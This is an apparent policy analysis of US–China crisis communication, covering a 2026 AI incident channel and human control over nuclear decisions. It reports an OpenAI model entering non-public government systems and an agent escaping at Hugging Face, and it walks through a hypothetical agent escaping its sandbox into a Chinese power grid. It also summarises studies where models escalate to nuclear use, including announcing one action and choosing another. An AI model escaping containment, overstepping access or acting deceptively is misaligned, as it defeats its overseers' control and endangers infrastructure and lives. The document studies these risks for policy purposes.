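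American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's. Chinese officials and scholars argue that a telephone link makes these patrols easier to continue because it makes them less likely to end in disaster. In their view, the United States is asking China to help manage a risk that the United States could remove by ending the patrols. Li Shangfu told the Singapore conference in 2023 that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters and airspace.

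American forces patrol near China's coast, which explains why Chinese negotiators keep returning to surveillance flights when Americans want to discuss procedures. But it does not explain the unanswered calls as well. The balloon was a Chinese craft over American territory, so a call about it would not have made any US patrol safer. The patrols have not depended on good communications either. American surveillance flights off China resumed in May 2001, within weeks of a crisis in which calls had gone unanswered. China has also kept returning to the maritime talks, which are meant to make such encounters safer.

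Deliberate protest best explains why Beijing did not take US calls in 2022 and 2023, while officials' lack of authority best explains its delay in responding on the morning of 1 April 2001. Naming duty officers in advance and letting them exchange facts without admitting fault could shorten such delays, but it would not help when a government has decided not to talk. The same arrangement would also suit the separate channel for AI incidents.

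### The memorandum of 2026

In September 2026 the usual positions seemed to reverse, with China asking for more military communication. Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026) reports that Xi, on a state visit to Washington, said the two militaries should keep up a regular dialogue to improve crisis prevention. On 26 September the Chinese government published its list of results from the visit. After eight numbered items, it added that the militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum "on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The statement gave no terms, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called it "light on details".

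Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of China's Office for International Military Cooperation in Washington on 2 and 3 November for a meeting of the two militaries' crisis communications working group. They discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), but announced no new arrangement. The Pentagon describes the working group as annual, but China's defence ministry counted this as its fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), and the two militaries first held talks of this kind in October 2020.

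The delay seems to come from the American side. In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the memorandum should cover. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？* cites a source in that report who says Beijing appears keen to finish, while American officials are divided over how far to take cooperation with China. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *SCMP* adds that China proposed the memorandum.

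If so, the seat-belt argument looks even weaker, at least as a description of current policy. Chinese officials may have decided that a crisis link is worth having after all, or they may want a document on "prevention" so that they can raise the issue of American patrols themselves. It is hard to tell which without a text, but the second possibility might also explain some of Washington's hesitation.

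A Chinese analyst quoted in the same report says the existing working groups are too junior, and that arrangements such as the maritime talks can deal only with tactical incidents like a close pass between two aircraft. They would be of little use in a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. A memorandum that covered such crises would have to reach officials close to Xi, who would be making the decisions. If it only added another voluntary telephone line, either government could still refuse a call, as China did in 2023.

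Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Korea Times still described the memorandum as unfinished on 3 December. As of 6 December 2026, neither government had announced a signature or published a draft. The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

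## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

Besides promising a military memorandum, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a separate channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Each has published roughly one sentence about it. As of 6 December, neither had said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or whether anyone had tested it.

### From Geneva to New York

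The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift from AI risks to politics and trade. That is probably only part of the explanation, since Chinese officials had reasons to raise export controls whomever the United States sent. The two governments did not talk officially about AI again for more than two years.

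MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos could do. Through Project Glasswing, the company shared the model with selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies therefore could not use the model to study the danger they faced, which gave Beijing a practical reason to want information from Washington. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but limited Mythos, the stronger model, to approved American users.

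Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry described the result more loosely, as an "intergovernmental dialogue".

The two governments clashed over AI during the summer. After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had copied it from American companies, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. In early September, Xiao criticised both governments and pointed out that Beijing had still not published an agenda for the talks, which left the United States to shape most of the agenda.

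Bessent proposed the incident channel on behalf of the United States to He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads the trade negotiations, in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of an article about trade. On 21 September, Trump had not yet decided whether to approve the "hotline", according to Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*.

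Trump did not sound keen. Before the summit he wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", a position he also attributed to China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. He approved the channel anyway, probably in part because it does not restrict what American companies may build.

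Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The same officials therefore negotiate over AI risks and tariffs in the same meetings. Bessent and He have the authority that some of the Geneva delegates lacked, but neither runs an agency that deals with software that has escaped human control.

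### What each government published

The White House published the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September in Washington. China's foreign ministry published its own list on 26 September. The two texts match on what little substance they contain.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
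| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Threshold, staff, response time | Not stated | Not stated |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers it because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text kept the usual term, "artificial intelligence". Asked about this, a Chinese spokesperson did not adopt the American wording, but said that Beijing respected it and that everyone could keep seeking a consensus as the technology developed.

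The difference could matter when an official has to decide whether to send a warning. Outside the Trump administration, superintelligence (SI) usually means a system far more capable than people. If a patrol boat's image-recognition software mistook a fishing vessel for a warship, the incident would plainly be AI-related, but an official could argue in good faith that it was not an SI incident.

### The round reported for 27 November

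According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement "firmly in command". He also said the channel would let them alert each other to serious incidents. China's published summary listed none of these tasks.

Bessent was due to discuss testing standards and the channel with He Lifeng in Shenzhen the following week. Hours before he left for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting American chips abroad, the kind of step Xiao had asked both governments to avoid before a meeting. Even before the new rule came out, Chinese officials would not say whether they expected progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. The summit went ahead on 19 November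 and produced the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day, but no progress on the channel was announced.

UDN then reported that the two governments had confirmed a round of the dialogue for 27 November, and that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. UDN named no source for the date. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month of the round.

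There is no good basis for saying that the round took place. As of 6 December, neither government appears to have announced that it happened, was postponed or produced anything. By contrast, when the two countries held farm trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry published a summary the next day (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). This difference weakly suggests a delay, but the officials may have met and had nothing to announce, or Washington may count the Shenzhen talks as the exchange it had promised "by November".

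### What the channel has to settle

The two countries first need to define an incident. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argues that they have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. Xiao's list of subjects for the channel includes unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious cyber events involving AI, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Only some of these are urgent enough to need an immediate phone call rather than an email.

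The Australian case shows how hard it is to draw the line. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, US and Chinese officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether the harm was trivial or whether an American program entering a government computer was serious in itself.

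A workable rule might therefore depend on where the software went and whether its operator still controls it, since the amount of damage usually becomes clear only later. An uncontrolled agent in the other country's government, power, hospital or banking systems would require a warning even if it had done no damage, but a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad advice would not.

It can also be unclear which government should report an incident. Bessent has spoken of each government notifying the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That works for a model running on an American company's servers. But nearly all Chinese models are open, and as MacCarthy and Schonander note, the developer of an open model may not know who has altered it. If a gang in a third country used an altered DeepSeek model to attack an American hospital, officials in Beijing might not know about the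 attack, and probably wouldn't consider it theirs to report. They could still help, because DeepSeek may understand the model better than anyone in Washington does.

Bessent and He are too senior to staff the channel themselves, and a duty officer who must wait for their approval will be slow to respond. Xiao's emergency contact points, which would link particular agencies, would avoid this delay if the people on duty could confirm receipt and exchange technical facts without seeking approval. They would need engineers on call and a quick way to reach their leaders when the facts look bad. Choosing the US agency is awkward. CAISI has the people who test models, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and Chinese companies may be reluctant to have their failures described to it.

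Neither government has published a deadline for notifying the other. Bessent has said only that notice should be prompt, according to EconoTimes. An AI agent can copy itself between networks in minutes, but a company may need days to learn why it escaped, so a rule that requires an explanation will delay the warning. It would make more sense for a government to send a bare notice within an hour or two of learning of the problem, and corrections afterwards.

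The recipient also has to know that the message came from the other government. Software can now imitate a minister's voice, and a criminal who got onto the channel could start the kind of crisis it was meant to prevent. Officials could deliver cryptographic keys through their embassies, as Washington and Moscow did with the 1963 hotline's coding tapes, and confirm urgent messages over a second line. Both lines should run on equipment separate from ordinary government networks, because the agent may have entered those networks. These measures would confirm who sent a message, but not whether its contents are true.

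Governments can't warn each other about accidents that companies hide from them. Triolo argues that both countries would first need to make companies report serious incidents. This matters particularly for laboratories that test unreleased models internally, since outsiders may not notice when a test goes wrong. In June Trump signed an order that set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on risks. It would help here only if companies used it to report incidents within hours, even when the reports embarrassed them.

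Companies and officials will hold back warnings that expose secrets or amount to an admission of fault. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Arguments over blame can also cause delay, as in 2001, when a dispute over an apology prolonged the EP-3 crew's detention. If every message opened with an agreed sentence stating that it admits no fault and accepts no liability, the two sides could share facts while lawyers and diplomats argued about blame.

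### An agent loose in a power company

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that can find and exploit software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment overnight, and by morning copies are running on computers at a power company in southern China. The American company notices after four hours and tells the US government two hours later.

American officials should send the first message at once, before anyone understands the cause. They should tell China that an AI agent from an American company is running without permission on computers there, when this began, which internet addresses the agent uses and how to recognise it. They should also list what the company has already shut down, admit what nobody knows yet and give a time for the next message. If they have confirmed with their own agencies that no part of the US government ordered the intrusion, they should say so.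 They don't need to reveal the model's weights or how the company trained it.

The hardest item is the flaw that let the agent in. Chinese engineers need to know about it to fix it, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of American computers, and a full description would give Beijing a working method of breaking into them. Washington could first name the vulnerable program and explain how to isolate it, then send the details when the manufacturer has a patch ready. This would leave the power company exposed for longer, and Chinese officials would know it.

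China would confirm receipt and say whether engineers can see the agent at the addresses given and whether the agent has reached the equipment that controls the electricity supply. Beijing would be wise to ask the Americans not to send anything into the network to hunt the agent down, because that would look like a second intrusion. It could say that it regards the cause as unknown for now, instead of accepting the American explanation, and that a power outage would change its view.

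Washington can't prove that no agency ordered the intrusion, but Beijing can check the addresses within minutes. Johnson's message about his aircraft carriers persuaded Moscow in 1967 because Soviet crews could see the ships. A list of addresses that proved accurate and complete would have a somewhat similar effect.

Xiao reports, encouragingly, that an open Chinese model developed by Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent during the real intrusion at Hugging Face in 2026. No government had to arrange this, because anyone could use the model. Engineers at a Chinese power company would presumably also use whatever tools they had, but they would lack information from the US about where the agent came from.

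### A false report about a ship

According to CNN, a chatbot's false report nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. Officials have cited Mythos, not the ship incident, as the reason for reviving the AI talks, so it would be wrong to present the September agreement as a response to the incident.

An error like this is harder to deal with than a runaway agent, because a commander who believes a false report doesn't know there is anything to warn anyone about. Asking the other country about the report might help. Suppose an AI system reports to an American commander that a Chinese freighter is carrying weapons parts, and a boarding team sets out. The United States could give Beijing the ship's name and position, explain that it has an unconfirmed report about the cargo, and ask who owns the ship, what it is carrying and where it last docked. It would also promise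 to keep the team at a stated distance until a stated time.

The Chinese side would need to answer those questions, provide a way to reach the ship's captain, and say what any Chinese warships nearby would do. The ship's papers could also be false, so the answer would not be conclusive. But if it contradicted the report, the commander would have a reason to check where the report came from before anyone boarded the ship. The Americans could ask without revealing their source, and neither side would have to mention AI.

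If the commander discovers the mistake while the boats are under way, the second message has to say that the report was wrong, that the team is turning back, and that no other unit is acting on the same information. Officers could easily forget the last part, but one false report may have gone to several commands, and a Chinese captain who sees one boat leave and another arrive will not be reassured. The ship's crew can see the boats turn round but can't tell whether a chatbot caused the mistake, and the cause makes no difference to their safety.

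A channel run by trade negotiators is the wrong place to handle military incidents. In the first minutes nobody may know that software caused the error, so a rule that sends AI incidents to one office and ordinary military incidents to another will fail when it is most needed. Armed forces should use the military link whatever the cause, even though past calls on it have gone unanswered, and use the AI incident channel afterwards to explain what went wrong with the software. The AI incident channel is best suited to civilian incidents.

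### How much the two sides should try to agree

MacCarthy and Schonander want the wider dialogue to share methods without bargaining. Specialists would meet regularly and concentrate on a few dangers, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or giving faulty advice that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two countries would "perhaps" also commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens, so the incident channel barely fits the proposal. To avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts.

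The idea of "parallel" action, in which neither government's steps depend on the other's, comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Such steps need no verification. For example, a country that tests whether an AI model can help people make biological weapons is safer even if its rival does not.

This applies less well to incident warnings. The sender suffers the embarrassment and risks exposing its secrets, and much of the benefit comes only if the recipient reads the message, believes it and holds back. Before describing an American company's failure, an American official may reasonably want to know that Beijing would do the same. So the channel needs some reciprocity, even if the rest of the dialogue can work without it.

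According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Triolo wanted the dialogue to do more and thought it could set up a crisis management mechanism in which the governments define red lines for cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use of AI by non-state actors. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for. In late September the governments agreed to the channel, which was part of the proposal, but they have announced no red lines. At least one item on Triolo's list, model theft, could undermine the rest. American companies already accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models, and if model theft were on the agenda, every such accusation could become an incident.

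Still, a channel needs some shared idea of what is unacceptable, or its operators won't know what to report. Xiao proposes a voluntary approach in which the two governments would identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither should carry out with AI. A joint technical group would meet regularly, and the emergency contact points would grow into a fuller crisis mechanism as trust improved. This plan is more ambitious than MacCarthy and Schonander's, and it starts with the easy administrative step.

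Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) put less weight on what officials discuss than on how often they talk. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research group, they argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The experience of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff handled real notices every day, supports this. Serious AI incidents should be much rarer, so the channel's operators would need other ways to practise, such as handling notices of minor software vulnerabilities or running monthly exercises with invented accidents.

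Routine contact may also appeal to Beijing. After the summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

### Lies and unanswered messages

A government could use the channel to lie. It might attack a power company on purpose and then call it an accident, or invent a warning to see how the other side's engineers respond. Governments can lie without a channel too, but a formal warning may carry more weight than a spokesman's denial, so a lie sent through the channel could do more damage.

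A warning should reassure more when a liar would lose more by sending it. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's systems and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the US government to send a warning in 90% of accidents and a false one in half of attacks. A warning should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to only 64%, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5).

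If a proper warning had to include the addresses and access routes that let Chinese engineers remove the agent, an attacker who sent one would wreck its own operation, and might do so only 10% of the time. After such a warning, the chance that the incident was an accident would rise to 90%. Secrecy might discourage honest warnings as well, but even if the US government sent such a detailed message in only 60% of accidents, the figure would be 86%. These percentages are invented, and officials would have little idea of the true ones, but they suggest that the two governments should agree in advance on the technical details every warning must contain. An attacker could still give up one operation to protect another.

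By the same arithmetic, Chinese officials with the first set of expectations who heard nothing would lower their estimate of the chance of an accident to about 17%, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), because an innocent government would usually have sent a warning. But the US government might be silent because the company had not told it. If Chinese officials knew that only 40% of accidents led to a warning, they would still put the chance of an accident at about 55% after hearing nothing. If the channel leads them to expect more warnings than companies' reporting can support, they could therefore mistake a real accident for an attack.

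The more familiar objection is that the recipient might not respond. China has declined American calls before, and if it were angry enough to do so again, it could also ignore an AI warning. Part of the reply is technical, since a written warning, unlike a phone call, can be useful without an answer. Chinese engineers could block the addresses listed in the warning even while their foreign ministry refused to speak to anyone. The sender would learn less, however, and would not know whether Beijing believed the warning.

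A political suspension of the whole channel would be worse, and the channel's place in the trade mechanism makes that more plausible. At the September summit the two leaders extended their trade truce by just two months. If a dispute over tariffs or chips halted the trade talks, an official would have to decide whether the AI incident channel stopped too, and nothing published so far covers that decision. The two governments could add a clause to the agreement saying that warnings continue when other talks stop. Neither could enforce it, but with a daily test message, like those on the 1963 hotline, each would at least know within a day if the other had stopped responding.

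## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

The best-known US–China agreement on military AI is one sentence long. Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The two leaders signed nothing, and neither government explained what it meant by control.

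### Where the sentence came from

In January 2021 an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended that the main nuclear powers declare that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They made the promise in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

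China took longer to make such a pledge. The South China Morning Post reported in November 2023 that Biden and Xi were about to make one in California, but they didn't. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, said the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one its allies had made, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. In Lima, Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

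A month later, Congress also made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section attaches no penalty to this policy. The Trump administration has maintained the same position, telling the NPT conference in May 2026 that the United States would retain a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them.

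Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack until that person has selected and authorised the target. Someone "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it, but does not have to approve each attack.

### Six steps from a satellite to a launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a government orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back. A response to a missile attack would go through roughly six steps:

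1. Detection: satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles.
2. Assessment: officers and computers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading.
3. Advice: commanders tell the leader what they believe is happening and set out the options.
4. Decision: the leader orders a nuclear strike or declines to.
5. Transmission: the order goes to the forces, with codes to prove that it is genuine.
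6. Launch: crews check the codes and fire.

The official statements cover different parts of this sequence.

| Statement | Detection, assessment, advice | Decision | Transmission, launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Covered | Covered if critical to "executing" it |
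| China's arms control white paper, 2025 | Not mentioned | People take "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons stay under human control |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The Lima statement is the narrowest commitment. A government could comply with it while software watched for attacks, assessed the threat, ranked the options and transmitted the order, as long as a person approved the use of nuclear weapons before the order went out. The allies' 2022 commitment covers more of this process, but it applies to "critical" actions and lets each government decide which ones those are.

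### Why no nuclear power supported the UN resolution

Mexico's proposed UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), would have settled the question of scope by demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It takes note of the Lima statement and asks other countries to make similar statements.

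The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States opposed the resolution even though the text cited the US pledge with approval.

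The Western powers said in a joint statement that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI, and they restated their 2022 promise (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). The United States probably had a second reason for its vote. On a broader resolution about military AI, it switched from yes in 2024 to no in 2025, and its diplomats warned of "a global governance regime" (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

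Russia argued that the discussion was premature and should take place mainly among the nuclear powers. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently. China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to a brief summary by RSIS.

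Some countries without nuclear weapons shared some of these objections. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on a paragraph about AI's technical faults because it thought the text mixed ordinary computer problems with those specific to AI. It also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt complained that Mexico had given up much of the original text to win over the nuclear powers, which had rejected the resolution anyway.

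### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the Soviet Union was under attack. Relations were already very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

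The error began at detection, when a satellite registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flame of rocket engines. The computer then compounded the error at the assessment step by rating its own warning as highly reliable.

Petrov rejected the computer's warning, mostly because of information the computer did not use. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not the five the computer had reported, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. The specialists watching the satellite's pictures could not see any missiles. Ground radar had not detected any either, though it was too early for radar to rule out an attack. He reported a false alarm, and later said that he had been only about half sure. Some minutes after his report, the radars still showed nothing.

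Petrov's report kept the alarm from reaching the later steps, so the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, never had to decide whether to launch, and nobody sent a launch order. Petrov could not have launched anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet commanders would have acted on satellite data alone, so the world may have been further from war than popular accounts suggest.

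The Lima pledge would have made no difference that night. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine and Andropov had then ordered a strike, a human would still have controlled the decision. Petrov made his judgement two steps earlier, at a stage the pledge does not cover.

### If software filters the warning

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If detection takes two minutes, assessment five, reaching and briefing the leader five, and sending and carrying out an order eight, the leader has ten minutes to decide. If a missile fired from a nearby submarine arrives in fifteen minutes, the leader has no time to decide, because the other steps alone take twenty.

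The best argument for using AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide. If software cut the assessment from five minutes to one, the leader would have fourteen minutes, perhaps enough to wait for the radars. Software might also be less likely than the Soviet computer to mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles. India told the UN committee that AI could improve nuclear command systems, and there is no reason to think it couldn't.

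But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train such software on. Developers would have to rely on simulations, test launches and old false alarms, and RSIS points out that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, for instance to make the system ignore certain threats.

Software could also mislead people who are checking it carefully. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in a million, and that satellites catch 99% of attacks but raise a false alarm on one night in 10,000. After a satellite alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%, because false alarms are roughly a hundred times as common as attacks. Now suppose that radars report missiles too, and that they also catch 99% of attacks but produce a false report one time in 1,000. If the two sensors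 fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91%.

If a single program processes both the satellite and radar data, one fault could put the same phantom missiles on both screens. In the worst case, every false alarm from the satellites would also appear on the radars. The officers would still see two confirmations, but the second would add no information, and the chance of a real attack would remain about 1%.

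The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack before any alarm. If a crisis made that chance one in 1,000, a single satellite alarm would raise it to 91%, so false alarms are most convincing when leaders already fear an attack.

### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to flag certain events. They responded correctly to only 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without an aid, although both groups' instruments showed the same information.

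Soldiers make the same mistake with far worse results. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery identified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew controlled the decision to fire and had about a minute to make it. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

Experience with AI seems to help people judge its advice, up to a point. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and those who knew more were better balanced. Petrov, who knew his system's weaknesses well, fits this pattern. His successors would need similar knowledge of software that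 even its developers may not fully understand, and they would need to see the raw data as well as the software's conclusion.

China's choices about human control matter more than they used to. It traditionally planned to use its small nuclear force only after absorbing an attack, so a false alarm was less dangerous. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launching on warning, before enemy missiles land. If that is right, Chinese officers will increasingly have to decide within minutes whether an apparent attack is real, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

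### Perimeter, the "dead hand"

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order a response. Their engineers built Perimeter, a system nicknamed the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying partly on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it.

The Soviet General Staff had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. Sensors then monitored the country for the flashes, shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether the General Staff was still in contact. If there were explosions and contact with the leadership had been lost, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles. The designers had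 considered a version without the officers, but according to Hoffman the leadership rejected it.

Perimeter would probably comply with the Lima sentence because people made the decision, although machines handled much of the detection, assessment and transmission. But those people would have been junior officers cut off from their superiors, in a system built solely for retaliation, and it is hard to say how free they would have felt to refuse.

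Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to rush to launch on an uncertain warning. The argument is sound as long as the system doesn't mistake an accident for an attack and commanders switch it on only in a real crisis.

The idea also has American supporters. In 2019 two defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time to decide, and that the United States should develop an automated response system based on AI to make deterrence more secure. Washington has not adopted the proposal.

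### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by having them play governments in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model then described the consequences.

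Rivera and colleagues tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4 without the usual training in how to behave. Each model played three scenarios ten times, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis. All five escalated at times, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came most often from the raw GPT-4. These models are now far out of date, so the study matters mainly as the first careful attempt at such a test.

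In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts, working in teams, through a fictional US–China crisis over Taiwan and had OpenAI models simulate the same teams. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but could be more aggressive. The models' choices also hardly changed when the researchers described the players as strict pacifists, which suggests that the models were poor at simulating how different people would argue.

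In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

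At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. Payne built in accidents that could make an action more severe than the one the model chose.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost all of them. When it knew that a game would end on a particular turn, it escalated sharply as the end approached and won 75% of the time. This is the result most relevant to nuclear warning, because a missile warning also imposes a deadline, and testing the model only without one would have made it look safe.

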